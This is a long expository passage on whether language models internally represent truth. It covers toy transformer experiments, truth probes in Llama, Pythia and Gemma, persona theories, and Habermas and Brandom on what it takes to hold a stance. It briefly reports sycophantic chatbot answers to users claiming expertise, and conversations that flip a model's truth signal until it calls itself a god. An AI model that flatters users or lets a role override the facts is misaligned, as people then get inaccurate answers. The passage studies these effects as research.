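|---|---|---|
| Nothing (it ignores the first statement) | 0.91 | 0.01 |
| The first statement was true | 0.99 | 0.001 |
| The first statement was false | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Training penalizes a model more when it gives less probability to the token that comes next. Measured in bits, the penalty is −log₂ of that probability. In this example, the average penalty for the second attribute is 0.72 bits if the model ignores the first statement and 0.40 bits if it uses it, so tracking truth reduces the average penalty by 0.32 bits per text.

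The general result compares a model that ignores the kind of text with one that knows it. Let ρ be the share of true texts and A the number of attributes. The model that ignores the kind of text gives the correct attribute a probability of α = ρ + (1 − ρ)/A and each wrong one β = (1 − ρ)/A, so its average penalty is

−α log₂ α − (1 − α) log₂ β

The model that knows the kind of text pays nothing on true texts and log₂ A on false ones, where it can only guess. Its average penalty is

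(1 − ρ) log₂ A

As A grows, α approaches ρ, because lucky draws become rare. Since log₂ β equals log₂(1 − ρ) − log₂ A, the first penalty comes to include the whole of the second, and subtracting leaves

saving → −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

This is the binary entropy of ρ, which measures the uncertainty of a yes-no question. It reaches its maximum of one bit when half the texts are true, and falls to 0.47 bits when 90 percent are true and 0.08 bits when 99 percent are. With only ten attributes, a model that knew the kind of text for certain would save 0.39 bits in the example. Inferring it from the first statement saves a little less, because the first statement in a false text sometimes happens to be true.

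The artificial world greatly exaggerates the incentive to track truth, because its two statements always come from the same kind of text. In the article figures, one certainly false mention raises the chance that another is certainly false from about 2 percent to only about 4 percent. Knowing the first label would save roughly 0.0003 bits in predicting the second, compared with about 0.15 bits if the two always agreed. A long article offers many more clues than one statement, but nobody has measured how much tracking truth could improve a model's predictions of real text.

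### How a one-layer model does it

Ravfogel and colleagues trained a transformer with a single attention layer on texts of this kind. When the model reaches the second subject, "Japan", the attention layer averages the contributions of the tokens so far. In the simplest version, each token has its own coordinates, so the researchers could identify each contribution.

"France" contributes the stored fact: it adds Paris and subtracts France. An attribute contributes the reverse, adding the subject it belongs to and subtracting itself. Leaving aside differences in strength, the first two tokens give

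"France, Paris": (Paris − France) + (France − Paris) = 0

"France, Rome": (Paris − France) + (Italy − Rome) = Paris − France + Italy − Rome

If the attribute in the text matches the stored one, everything cancels. If it doesn't, four leftover terms make the vector longer.

Normalization then divides the vector by its length. Suppose that, without any leftovers, the vector at "Japan" has a length of 1.5 and includes a value of 1 for Tokyo, the stored answer for the second subject. After the true statement, the 1 becomes 1/1.5, or 0.67. After the false one, four leftovers of size 1 increase the length to √(1.5² + 4) = 2.5, so the value for Tokyo is only 0.4.

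To get probabilities, the model multiplies these scores by a constant, about 9 in a version with 20 subjects, and exponentiates them. After the true statement, Tokyo is about 400 times as likely as a token with a score of zero. After the false statement, it is only 37 times as likely, and Paris is as likely as Tokyo. The model therefore gives the stored answer a higher probability after a true statement than after a false one.

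Normalization also lets a linear probe detect truth. Before normalization, the leftovers point in different directions for different subjects, and Ravfogel and colleagues prove that no single direction separates true statements from false ones. But each vector also has a constant part that marks the token's position in the text. Normalization divides the vector by its length, which is greater after a false statement, so the constant part ends up smaller, just as the score for Tokyo does. A probe can therefore tell true statements from false ones by the size of the constant part.

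The model learns in two phases. In a version with 512 subjects, trainable embeddings and 99 percent true texts, it memorized the facts within the first 1,000 batches. At that point it predicted the correct second attribute with near certainty even in false texts. The truth signal appeared abruptly after about 7,500 batches, or around a million texts, and the model's confidence in false texts fell around the same time. This order makes sense because a model can't detect a mismatch with a fact it hasn't stored. The signal took longer to appear when a larger share of texts was true, but it still appeared when 99.9 percent were true.

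Ravfogel and colleagues found the same two phases when they trained small transformers, with two to nine layers, on English sentences. The training data covered one type of fact at a time, such as where a person works, and always paired sentences that were both true or both false.

### The hypothesis in pretrained models

These models all learned from texts built to fit the hypothesis, so Ravfogel and colleagues also tested models that other developers had trained on ordinary text. They gave Llama-3-8B sentences about which language a person speaks and measured the probability it assigned to the correct last word. That probability was about 4.5 times lower after two false sentences than after two true ones. To link this drop to the truth signal, they steered the model towards truth at layer 11, using a difference-of-means direction. The correct word then tended to become more probable, even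 after false sentences. The hypothesis predicts both results, but they cover only one type of fact.

To see whether a larger model also learns in two phases, they used Pythia-6.9B, an open model whose developers published copies saved throughout its training. For each copy, they measured how often it completed a fact correctly, how well a probe could tell whether the preceding statements were true, and how much more uncertain the model was after false statements than after true ones.

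| Training step | Facts completed correctly | AUROC of the truth probe | Extra uncertainty after false statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.47 | 0.01 |
| 3,000 | 24% | 0.59 | 0.22 |
| 10,000 | 55% | 0.67 | 0.29 |
| 40,000 | 73% | 0.76 | 0.33 |
| 80,000 | 82% | 0.80 | 0.42 |
| 143,000 | 88% | 0.83 | 0.52 |

The phases overlap much more here than in the toy model. The probe improves while the model is still learning facts, perhaps because training keeps introducing new ones. Ravfogel and colleagues also found no sign that normalization creates the signal in Pythia; the signal instead builds up gradually over many layers. They present their circuit as one possible mechanism. The tests support the broader idea that models learn facts and then become sensitive to violations of them, but not the specific mechanism.

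### Inferring the speaker

A related explanation is that authors differ in what they believe and how they write, so a model can better predict the rest of a text if it infers what kind of author wrote the beginning. Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, demonstrated this with an imaginary encyclopedia. A third of its authors believed one set of propositions, a third believed another, and a third believed both sets, even where they contradicted each other. Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 articles without any information about their authors. A linear probe identified the type of author with 98 percent accuracy from the network's activation at the fifth token of an article. When Andreas started the network from the average activation for the first type of author, 89 percent of the articles it wrote fitted that type.

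The encyclopedia and the network both contradict themselves from one article to the next. Andreas concludes that a model trained on text by authors who disagree has no beliefs as a whole, and that the only beliefs are those of the author it is modelling at the time.

Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023), in *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, apply the idea to truth. A health agency and a newspaper write about different subjects but may share a formal style and agree on many facts. Joshi and colleagues suggest that models group such sources into a "truthful persona", which lets them generalize truthfulness from one topic to another.

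"Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models" tested whether Alpaca infers a truthful or untruthful persona from a question, using TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. A probe that saw only the model's activations for the question predicted, somewhat better than chance, whether the answer would be truthful. The probe can't have detected an assessment of the answer, because the model hadn't produced the answer yet. It may have detected the persona that the model had inferred, but it may also have picked up on trick wording in the question.

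Joshi and colleagues then fine-tuned Alpaca on truthful answers to some TruthfulQA questions and tested it on others that involved none of the same facts. The share of truthful answers rose from 39 to 74 percent. Fine-tuning on untruthful answers lowered it to 10 percent, and fine-tuning on ordinary trivia didn't raise it. Learning a few truthful answers had apparently changed how the model answered in general. Some of the gain may come from a shortcut, because "no" is often the right answer to TruthfulQA's questions. On a separate set of misconceptions, truthfulness rose only from 54 to 59 percent, which is within the margin of error.

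The most direct evidence comes from Joshi and colleagues, who trained small models on equations in an artificial arithmetic. Each operator had two interpretations, such as addition and subtraction, and the researchers randomly chose one to count as true. The equations came from several named agents. In one version of the training data, some agents were mostly truthful about every operator and others were mostly untruthful. In the other, each agent was truthful about different operators, so there was no truthful group.

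The models then had to predict how an agent would use an operator they had never seen that agent use. When the training data included a truthful group, they predicted true answers for an agent that had been truthful so far. Without such a group, they showed no clear pattern, and they mostly predicted false answers for the most truthful agent because the agent most similar to it got that operator wrong. Both versions of the training data contained true answers for every operator, but the models could generalize truthfulness only when the same agents were truthful across operators.

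In the version with a truthful group, probes could recover both the true and the false answer from the model's activations, whichever kind of agent was speaking. Joshi and colleagues infer that the model computes both answers and picks the one that fits the speaker. If so, only its link to a group of speakers sets the true answer apart inside the model.

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), researchers at Anthropic, which develops Claude, extend the account to chatbots in *The Persona Selection Model*. In their view, a model learns to simulate many characters in pre-training, and later training refines one of them, the Assistant. They attribute beliefs to the Assistant, much as a reader attributes beliefs to a character in a novel. They are unsure how much of a chatbot's behaviour this explains. Mahadik and Skapars (2026) give the account some support in *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in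 Persona Coordinates?*, which reports a direction in small Llama models that separates honest characters from deceptive ones.

The two explanations are compatible. In the artificial world of Ravfogel and colleagues, each text has a hidden property, whether it is true or false, which amounts to a persona with only two possible values. But their texts contain no stylistic clues, so a truth signal can arise even when reliable and unreliable speakers sound the same.

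### From a feature's origin to its content

A truth signal that arises because it helps prediction may be only a predictive feature. One reason to think so is that the "true" attribute in the toy model is just the one that most often follows its subject in training. If nearly all the training texts had given Rome as the capital of France, the same circuit would have treated "Paris" as the error.

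In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) tested whether learning to predict text favours truth when correct answers are no more common than wrong ones. The training data contained each mathematics problem twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one produced by an error generator. Krestnikov measured the probability the model gave the correct solution as a share of the total it gave to that solution and every wrong one the generator could have produced. A model that only reproduced the frequencies in its training data would score 50 percent.

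When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters preferred the correct solution in 59 percent of pairs. When the wrong solutions all followed one consistent false rule, the preference disappeared, and models with 418 million to 3 billion parameters preferred the correct solution in 49 to 51 percent of pairs. One differently constructed false rule was an exception, at 56 percent, and Krestnikov doesn't know why. When 60 percent of the solutions followed a consistent false rule, a model preferred the false solution in 72 percent of pairs.

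Krestnikov also replaced names consistently in Wikipedia paragraphs, for example changing every "France" to "Japan". Models trained on equal amounts of original and altered text didn't prefer the originals. Krestnikov concludes that in these settings, learning to predict text doesn't give models an inherent "truth compass".

These models are tiny by current standards, and the false rules are artificial, but the results fit the toy model well. Training a model to predict text favors whatever is frequent or consistent. Truth often has an advantage in real text because accurate reports of the same event agree, while independent mistakes vary, but this advantage disappears when many authors share a misconception.

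That still doesn't show what the signal represents. Herrmann and Levinstein draw a comparison with evolution, which selects for reproductive success. An animal's visual states nevertheless represent things such as predators, not its chances of having offspring. Similarly, a model may have a truth signal because it helps predict text, even if the signal represents something other than prediction.

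Teleosemantics, a family of philosophical theories, makes this idea more precise. It holds that a mental state's function determines what it represents, and that its function is whatever explains why selection favoured it. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* extends this to language models by treating training as a kind of selection, in which parameters that reduce prediction error persist. A state would then represent whatever it had to correspond to in order to improve prediction. In the toy model, that is a match between the text and what the model has stored. Such a match is more than a guess about the next token but less than truth, since the stored information may be wrong.

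*The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) sets two conditions for a state to refer to the world. The state must carry information about the world, and its history must determine what would count as an error. A model trained on text can meet the first condition indirectly, because many authors have observed what they describe. The second is harder to meet. If the standard for error comes from prediction alone, a state that marks a popular misconception as true is not in error, because it predicted the text correctly.

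Later training may give a model's internal truth signal a function beyond predicting what people write. Developers reinforce accurate answers, as Marks and colleagues note, so a state that marks a misconception as true can now lower the model's reward, and training may keep or change the state according to whether it leads to correct answers. But raters also reward answers that please them, and they can't reward a truth they don't recognize. Marks and colleagues also report that features usually represent similar concepts before and after this training, so it may change how the model uses the signal more than what the signal represents. Later training can't explain why the signal first arises, since truth probes also work on models that have only been pre-trained.

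Supporters of the predictive view can reply with a case that Andreas describes. A model trained on Amazon product reviews developed a single unit that tracked whether a review was positive. The unit predicted whether the star rating was positive or negative with 92 percent accuracy, and fixing its value made the model write favourable or unfavourable reviews. Researchers could read the unit and the model used it, but nobody would conclude that the model liked the products. The unit represented a reviewer's attitude. A truth signal could similarly represent what kind of author is writing, and steering it would still change the output.

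The best answer is that a truth signal requires knowledge that the review unit doesn't. A model can often recognize a favourable review from words such as "excellent" without knowing anything about the product. The model in the toy world has to compare "France, Rome" with a stored fact about France to detect the mismatch, because the text contains no other clue. People do something similar when they check a claim against memory, and what they remember also comes largely from what others have said.

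In the simplest version of the toy model, with attention fixed, this comparison emerged even when every training text was true. Separating true from false could not have improved prediction on such texts, so the comparison was a side effect of how the model stored facts. When the model could also learn where to attend, it learned to ignore the first statement, and the signal did not appear. A truth signal may therefore arise partly from how a model stores knowledge, and only partly because recognizing unreliable text helps prediction.

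To decide between the two views, researchers need claims whose truth doesn't depend on what most texts say. Jayabahu's game with two queues nearly meets this requirement, since no fact memorized from training could supply the answer. But Jayabahu trained the probe on the game itself. To show that models have a truth signal that reflects more than the answer most texts give, researchers would need a probe trained on ordinary facts that works on newly computed results and marks popular misconceptions as false.

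## The case that assessing a claim requires answering for reasons

A probe that passed this test would separate true claims from false ones even where most texts get them wrong. On the view that draws on Habermas, the model still wouldn't be judging those claims unless it could answer for its verdicts.

Habermas set out the idea in *The Theory of Communicative Action* (1981), a two-volume work of social theory. He wanted to explain how people coordinate their actions by talking, without threats or bribes, and he needed a theory of meaning to do that. *On the Pragmatics of Communication* (1998) reprints the chapter on meaning, along with a 1985 reply to critics in which he plainly states his thesis about reasons.

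### What a speaker vouches for

Habermas gives the example of someone predicting that rain will spoil the vacation. The speaker implicitly claims that the prediction is true, that it is right to say so in the situation, and that they mean it. A hearer can object to any of these validity claims, for example by saying that the forecast is dry, that the remark is unkind to a friend who has looked forward to the trip for months, or that the speaker doesn't want to go.

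Habermas holds that there are exactly three such claims, but he never fully shows that there are only three. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas* mentions a critic, Dorschel, who pointed out that a hearer can also reject an utterance for its volume or style.

Raising a validity claim differs from giving an order backed by force because the hearer can argue with the claim. Habermas compares two ways of getting someone to stop smoking. A person who simply demands it relies on fear of a penalty or hope of a reward to motivate the smoker. A flight attendant who tells passengers to stop smoking before landing relies on safety regulations. If a passenger resists, the attendant will cite the regulations rather than the penalty, and a passenger who thinks the regulations are unjustified has to say why.

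This also explains why people rely on claims they can't check on the spot, such as most weather predictions. According to Habermas, the speaker offers a kind of warranty that they will give convincing reasons if the hearer asks. The hearer relies on that warranty, so a prediction can persuade even if it later turns out to be false.

Sincerity works differently, because only speakers' later conduct, and no argument, can establish that they mean what they say. Factual claims also have consequences for conduct, though less direct ones. If a speaker and a hearer agree that rain is coming, they commit themselves to acting on a view of the situation that is consistent with rain. If the speaker then books a picnic on the beach, the hearer has grounds for complaint.

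The translator's introduction to Habermas (2001), a volume built around lectures from 1971, calls this readiness to justify what one says "accountability". People normally assume others have it and notice it only when a conversation breaks down.

### From understanding to judging

So far this is an account of speakers. The stronger thesis is about anyone who understands them, and it has six steps:

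1. A speaker implicitly claims that an utterance is true, right and sincere, and vouches for those claims.
2. To understand the utterance is to know what would make it acceptable to a hearer.
3. To know this, the hearer has to know what reasons, or what sorts of reasons, the speaker could give for it.
4. Any reason can grow into an argument, and people understand an argument only by working through it for themselves, using some standard of good reasoning.
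5. The standards they bring to this are their own, and while using them they treat them as valid for everybody rather than as a local custom.
6. So nobody can understand reasons without judging them, at least implicitly.

In the second step, Habermas adapts an idea from the British philosopher Michael Dummett. People understand many sentences whose truth conditions nobody can check, such as a sentence about the weather on a particular morning ten thousand years ago. Dummett's explanation is that people know what would justify asserting them. Habermas extends this from assertions to everything people do with words: "We understand a speech act when we know what makes it acceptable." To understand the prediction about the vacation, a hearer must know both what would make it true and what could give the speaker convincing reasons for believing it.

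The first three steps don't yet lead to judgment, because a hearer could know what would make a prediction acceptable without deciding whether to accept it. In the 1981 chapter, Habermas separates three reactions to an utterance: grasping its meaning, answering yes or no, and acting on the resulting agreement. The argument therefore depends on the fourth and fifth steps, whose wording here follows his 1985 reply. In that reply, he concludes that "we cannot understand reasons without at least implicitly evaluating them", and admits that the thesis is rather strong.

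The words "at least implicitly" matter when the thesis is applied to language models. A reader can reject an argument without saying so. A model might do the same when it summarizes an argument without comment, so the lack of a verdict in its output would not show that it hadn't reached one.

Habermas defends the fifth step by arguing that an interpreter of an argument has to take part in it, if only in thought. An ethnographer can record which arguments convinced the people of a village, but an argument that convinced them isn't necessarily a good one. The American philosopher Richard Rorty proposed dropping this distinction and speaking only of the arguments a community accepts at a given time. Habermas replies that nobody could recognize what the villagers do as arguing without having learned, by taking part in arguments, what it is to make a claim meant to hold beyond one's own circle.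 He therefore calls the social scientist a "virtual participant" in the conversations under study.

A language model in pre-training is in much the same position as Rorty's spectator. Its training text shows which claims people accept and which arguments convince which audiences, and training rewards it for predicting both. Reinforcement learning from human feedback also rewards it for convincing another audience, the raters. Neither procedure directly rewards the model for distinguishing a good argument from a successful one. It may still learn the difference, since good arguments tend to succeed. But on Habermas's account, a system that could only predict what convinces people would not yet understand their reasons.

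### Can anyone understand reasons without judging them?

The main objection to this thesis comes from Thomas McCarthy, an American philosopher who translated much of Habermas's work into English. According to Habermas, McCarthy accepts that an interpreter can agree or disagree with someone's reasons, but says they can also leave open whether those reasons are good. For example, a historian of religion can explain why a sect expected the world to end in a certain year without deciding whether its reasoning was good.

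Habermas answers that leaving the question open is also a position, which a person takes for reasons, just like a yes or a no. He adds that leaving it open usually shows that the interpretation is unfinished. His example is Aristotle's physics. Modern readers who can't say how Aristotle's explanations of nature relate to Newton's don't know exactly what Aristotle was trying to explain. If they describe the two as competing systems and decline to choose, Habermas thinks they come close to admitting that they don't yet understand Aristotle as well as they understand Newton. He treats myths the same way. To understand mythical thinking, a reader must be able to say why people had good reasons to trust it, which requires comparing their kind of explanation with the kind the reader accepts.

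This reply is more convincing for texts that are hard to understand than for texts whose reasons are clear. Suppose an astrologer predicts rain because the moon is in a water sign. Someone who has studied an astrology handbook can say in advance which reasons the astrologer will give and why clients find them persuasive. This person may well think astrology is nonsense, but they would know the same reasons even if they had never considered whether it works.

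Habermas could answer that such a person knows which inferences astrology allows but not why anyone would take the moon's position as a reason to expect rain. Whether the person is missing anything depends on what a reason is. An observer can learn about reasons as they would about diets or dress if a reason is whatever leads a group to accept a claim. But if a reason is something that counts in favour of a claim, seeing it as a reason already involves judging that it supports the claim to some degree.

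Even on this reading, the judgment may only be about how well a reason supports a claim, which is different from judging whether the claim is true. A person can see that a dry forecast counts against rain and still have no view on whether it will rain, perhaps because the sky looks dark. Habermas makes a good case that understanding reasons involves judging how well they support a claim, at least where there is no handbook to go by, but his argument doesn't show that understanding a claim involves deciding whether it is true.

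Habermas counts abstention as a position, alongside yes and no. This could make his thesis empty, since any reader who neither accepts nor rejects a claim would automatically be abstaining. He avoids this only by requiring that people abstain for a reason. Someone who can't choose between two conflicting forecasts is suspending judgment about whether it will rain, while someone who has never thought about it is not. A truth probe's score alone doesn't distinguish these cases. A score halfway between true and false might mean that the model has weighed conflicting evidence, or that the activations contain nothing relevant to the question.

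Other critics attack the theory of meaning itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the philosopher Joseph Heath's objection that Dummett's idea works for assertions because people build their meanings out of the meanings of words, which is how they can understand sentences they have never met before. What a speaker does with a sentence, such as warning or promising, has no such structure. Heath concludes that perhaps only the claim to truth belongs to the meaning of an utterance. For instance, a hearer can understand "You ought to fast on Fridays" without knowing how the speaker would justify it. The entry also reports a worry that Habermas confuses understanding what people say with agreeing with them about how to act. He later distinguished a weak form of communication, in which speakers claim only that what they say is true, from a strong form that also rests on shared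 norms.

Heath's objection does little to weaken Habermas's argument as used here, because most experiments on truth signals use plain assertions. But because of the objection, the argument would need a separate defence before it could be extended to moral claims, such as the ethical statements on which Ying and colleagues tested their probes.

### Commitments and who keeps track of them

The American philosopher Robert Brandom reaches a similar standard through a different argument. In *Making It Explicit* (1994), he describes conversation as a game of giving and asking for reasons, in which each participant keeps score of what the others are committed to. A speaker who asserts something becomes committed to it and to whatever follows from it, and loses the right to claim anything incompatible with it. Whether the speaker is entitled to the commitment is a separate question. Others often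 grant entitlement by default, but if someone raises a serious challenge, the speaker has to defend the claim or withdraw it.

A speaker who predicts rain on Saturday is also committed to the grass being wet, and can't consistently recommend a picnic on it. If asked why it will rain, the speaker cites the forecast, which is usually enough. If a friend points out that the forecast was for a different city, the speaker is still committed to the prediction but no longer entitled to it. The speaker can then look for a better reason or take the prediction back. A speaker who takes it back should also take back the advice to cancel the picnic, unless something else supports that advice.

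Brandom contrasts speakers with a parrot that has learned to squawk "That's red" at red things. The parrot may be as reliable as any person, but it doesn't understand that being red means being coloured or rules out being green, and its squawk doesn't commit it to anything. A truth signal that responded reliably to false sentences but affected nothing else in the model would be much like the parrot's squawk.

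On this account, a scorekeeper has to track both what the speaker is committed to and what the scorekeeper accepts. This partly answers McCarthy's objection, because the student of astrology can record that the astrologer takes the moon's position as a reason for rain without accepting it as one. But to judge whether the astrologer is entitled to the prediction, the student has to use their own standard of what counts as a good reason.

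Brandom's account also changes where to look for a stance. On his account, a commitment is a social status, like owing money. It depends partly on how other people treat what the speaker said, so failing to find a commitment in a model's activations would not show that the model has none. Researchers could still find out whether the model has the abilities a speaker needs to keep a commitment, such as recognizing what follows from it and noticing when a reason has failed.

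### Are chatbots parties to a conversation?

Monti (2026), in *On the Discourse Ethics of Large Language Models*, argues that chatbots are not proper communicative agents by Habermas's standards. They adapt to what users write, but they do not reflect on their own conduct and reorient it in light of norms, as his theory requires. Monti calls them linguistic machines. They still affect how people communicate, because users gradually come to depend on them for the language they use to think about their needs and wants. Monti warns that whoever controls these systems could use them to spread particular values without open debate.

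Chatbots' adapting to their users settles little by itself, since people who change their minds in an argument are also adapting to what they have heard. It matters whether chatbots respond to the argument or to something else, such as the user's annoyance. The sycophantic answers that Ying and colleagues collected are some evidence for Monti's view, but they aren't pure cases of giving in to pressure, because the users claimed expertise, which is some reason to trust a person's answer. A better test would compare how chatbots respond to a user who offers a relevant argument and to one who merely insists.

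Suppose a chatbot has a weather report in its prompt and tells a user that rain will spoil Saturday's picnic. When the user asks why, it cites the report. The user then points out that the report is for another city, and the chatbot withdraws the prediction and the advice based on it. A scorekeeper of Brandom's kind could follow this conversation just as if the chatbot were a person, recording that it undertook a commitment, defended it, lost its entitlement and gave up the claim.

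A chatbot still differs from a person who makes predictions. Unless the system stores the conversation, the chatbot's commitment disappears when the user closes the window, and the next user may get the same mistaken prediction. A person who keeps making bad predictions loses credibility and usually minds. The chatbot's users may also stop trusting it, but the commercial and legal consequences fall on its developer. One might therefore accept that the chatbot is the author of its answers, since no person composed them, but hold that its competence comes from people. People worked out what counts as a reason to expect rain, the model learned this from their texts, and people remain responsible for what it writes.

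The part of this argument about learning is weak, because nearly everyone learns from other people what counts as a reason, and an ability learned from others can become the learner's own. The part about responsibility is stronger, because being responsible requires more than ability. For example, a ten-year-old may understand a contract and still be too young to enter into one.

### Answering to truth or to other people

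Another approach puts less emphasis on the social side of assessment. A belief can be wrong even if nobody ever asks about it, as when someone thinks on a Wednesday that it is Tuesday. A guess about what a friend will say is held to a different standard. If someone guesses that the friend will say it is Tuesday, and the friend does, the guess is correct whatever day it is. On this approach, the question is which standard applies to a model's internal states.

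In *Are Language Models Rational?* (2024), Hofweber, Hase and colleagues ask whether models are subject to norms of coherence, which forbid, for example, believing both a claim and its negation. They conclude that these norms apply to some language models but not others, depending on whether a model's internal states should be judged by whether they are true. They also propose a way to measure how strongly a model believes something from its next-token probabilities alone.

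A model might give a probability of 0.7 to a claim and 0.7 to its negation. Both numbers can be right if they estimate how often people in two different communities agree with each sentence. But if they measure how likely each sentence is to be true, at least one has to change, because the two should add up to one. Which standard applies may depend on whether later training has given the model's internal states a function beyond predicting text.

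If answering to truth is enough for belief, a model could have beliefs without being able to answer for them to anyone. Habermas would probably object that a standard means little if nobody can apply it. Following Wittgenstein, he argues that nobody can follow a rule entirely alone, because someone else must be able, at least in principle, to check whether they are following it correctly. The translator's introduction to Habermas applies this to what Habermas calls "monological language users", imaginary beings with beliefs and desires but no dealings with one another. He denies that what they have is really a language.

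A model doesn't fit this description, since people write its training texts, talk to it and grade its answers. But people may not ask it to answer for its assessments. Researchers who check a truth signal against labels usually don't raise discrepancies with the model and give it a chance to reply.

Much of the disagreement also arises because the two sides are asking about different things. A dog can believe there is food in its bowl, and no one expects it to say why. Habermas doesn't deny that such simpler states exist. In the 1985 reply, he says that the ability to make claims that point beyond one's own circle turns opinions into convictions. His standard is therefore too demanding for belief in general. Whether a model's truth signal amounts to a belief depends on criteria such as the four Herrmann and Levinstein propose, and a model could meet those without taking a stance in Habermas's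 sense.

### Whether the difference would show in behaviour

Functionalists define each kind of mental state by what it does, including its causes and effects, rather than by what it is made of. A functionalist can accept everything Habermas and Brandom require of a speaker and add that defending, revising and withdrawing claims are things a system does, which researchers can test for. If a model does them all reliably, in unfamiliar cases and under pressure, it would be arbitrary to deny that it takes positions merely because it is a machine.

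Defenders of Habermas can answer that a model might produce a defence only because people in its training texts defended themselves. A convincing paragraph of reasons would then be more predicted text, with no bearing on why the model gave its verdict. This worry is serious, but experiments can investigate it. Researchers can remove or alter the fact that the model cites and see whether its verdict changes. If the chatbot predicts rain because of the weather report, replacing the report with one that forecasts dry weather should change the prediction. If the chatbot still predicts rain and gives another justification, its prediction did not depend on the report.

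People sometimes fail this kind of test too, citing reasons, often in good faith, that had no influence on their decisions. A single failure therefore shouldn't disqualify a model, any more than it disqualifies a person. But a model that nearly always failed could reasonably be disqualified, because a listener could learn almost nothing from its reasons about what might change its verdict.

The functionalist reply is persuasive about the abilities involved in taking a stance, but less so about responsibility. Experiments can show whether a model is able to do what someone with a stance does, which is more than a truth probe can show. They can't settle whether people should hold the model to what it says, because that also depends on whether it can keep a promise from one conversation to the next and on whom people can turn to if it doesn't.

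### Marks of a stance that experiments could look for

An experiment on whether a model takes a stance would have to look for at least the following:

- A verdict of the system's own. The model should mark a claim as true, false or undecided independently of what the user wants to hear and of what the author of the text believes. To test this, researchers need cases in which these come apart, such as a confident article with a false claim and a user who hopes it is true. They also need to separate suspended judgment from having no verdict at all. A model that is suspending judgment should move towards a verdict once one side of the evidence gives way.

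- Sensitivity to reasons. The verdict should change when the model receives a good reason to change it, and much less when someone merely insists. It should also change back if the reason turns out to be mistaken, for example because the user misread the name of the city on the weather report.

- Consequences for what follows. A model that has rejected a claim shouldn't rely on it three paragraphs later. If it withdraws the prediction of rain, it should also withdraw the advice to move the picnic indoors. Steering can test this from the inside as well, as in Herrmann and Levinstein's example of the umbrella.

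Sensitivity to reasons is the easiest of these to express as a number:

sensitivity = shift after a relevant reason − shift after equally firm insistence

Suppose the chatbot gives rain a probability of 0.9. After it is told that the report was for another city, the probability falls to 0.3, a shift of 0.6. In a separate run, the user says only "No, it will be dry", and the probability falls to 0.8, a shift of 0.1. The sensitivity is the difference between the two shifts, 0.5. A chatbot whose probability fell to 0.3 in both runs would score zero, although it would look open-minded to someone who read only the first run.

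## Whose truth is represented when a model plays a role or follows a conversation

If a model has its own assessment of whether a claim is true, that assessment should stay the same when the model changes roles. A model can write as an astrologer in one conversation and as an astronomer in another. Its internal truth signal might mark the astrologer's forecast as false in both, even while the model writes what each character would say. Or the signal might mark as true whatever the current character accepts, in which case a probe detects the character's opinion and the model may have none of its own. Experiments from 2026 give some evidence for each possibility, and the answer seems to depend on which claims the researchers tested and where in the text they measured the signal.

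### A truth signal that reverses during a conversation

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, followed a truth signal from the first message to the last. Their main model was Gemma 3 27B, an open chat model from Google. They wrote yes-or-no questions, attached each answer in turn, and saved the activation at the word "Yes" or "No". A logistic regression probe then learned to separate right answers from wrong ones on general questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum. They call the direction it found "factuality" and summarize how well it works with a margin:

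margin = sum over all questions of (score of the right answer − score of the wrong answer)

If the probe gives the right answer to a question a score of 3 and the wrong one −2, the question adds 5 to the margin. If the scores change to −1 and 2 during a conversation, the question adds −3, because the probe now scores the wrong answer higher.

In their warm-up test, a user announces that it is "opposite day" and asks for the opposite of the real answer to every question. Two sample questions follow with inverted answers, so that the chatbot agrees, for example, that the Earth is larger than the sun. After these three exchanges, the factuality direction had reversed on science questions outside its training set, as had a direction for ethics fitted in the same way. Gemma's accuracy on general questions also fell from 99 to 12 percent.

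The probe might have learned which answer the model is supposed to give, as happened with Jayabahu's allies and rivals. Lampinen and colleagues therefore fitted a new probe to general questions both with and without the opposite-day game, always labelling the factually correct answer as correct. This required the new direction to track factual correctness even when the game inverted the answers.

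Lampinen and colleagues then tested this sturdier probe on two conversations that Gemma had not taken part in. In one, from earlier published research, a chatbot discusses its own consciousness. In the other, a chatbot talks about the spiritual power of chakras and ends up describing itself as a god. The researchers put each transcript into Gemma's prompt as though Gemma had written the chatbot's half, and asked their questions at several points in it. The probe still ranked right answers above wrong ones on general questions, but its ranking reversed on questions about the conversation's topic. Gemma's own answers followed a similar pattern. After the chakras conversation, it got 95 percent of general questions right but none of the questions about chakras, compared with 78 percent of the chakra questions without the conversation.

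The effect was much the same when the researchers held a live conversation with Gemma, repeating the user's side of the consciousness transcript as closely as they could. The reversal was somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, and the 4-billion-parameter version showed little change. The label-free method of Burns and colleagues did worse than the supervised probe, and after a long conversation it often did worse than chance even on general questions.

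These results don't show whether the conversation persuaded the model or only gave it a role to play. To find out, Lampinen and colleagues used a script in which two copies of a language model argue about whether they are conscious. After a few turns, the probe's ranking swung back and forth depending on which side was speaking. Someone persuaded by an argument would not change their mind every time the other side spoke, so the researchers conclude that the direction follows the role and that the model's knowledge has not changed.

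They also ended the chakras conversation with an added exchange in which the user reveals that it was an evaluation and the chatbot criticizes its earlier answers. The margin moved back towards the correct answers but did not get above zero.

Stories had much less effect. When the chatbot wrote science fiction about a civilization inside the sun at the user's request, the signal on related questions hardly moved. A story in which a language model named Gemma becomes conscious moved it more, though still far less than the conversations did. One explanation is that telling a story doesn't commit the teller to its truth, so a model in that role needn't keep treating the story as true afterwards. Familiarity may also matter. *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that treating well-known fictional statements as true generally changes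 a model's other truth judgments less than doing the same with unfamiliar, machine-generated ones.

The questions about consciousness are a weak test of whether a conversation reverses how the model represents true and false answers. Nobody can be certain of the right answers, and the word "you" in "Do you experience qualia?" may refer to the character. If the character is a conscious machine, "yes" is correct within the fiction. The chakras conversation is better evidence, because the researchers chose it for its less ambiguous answers. Steering with a direction that pushed Gemma towards "yes" on chakras questions in an empty conversation pushed it towards "no" after the chakras transcript. The consciousness conversation caused no such reversal.

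### Playing a character from the past

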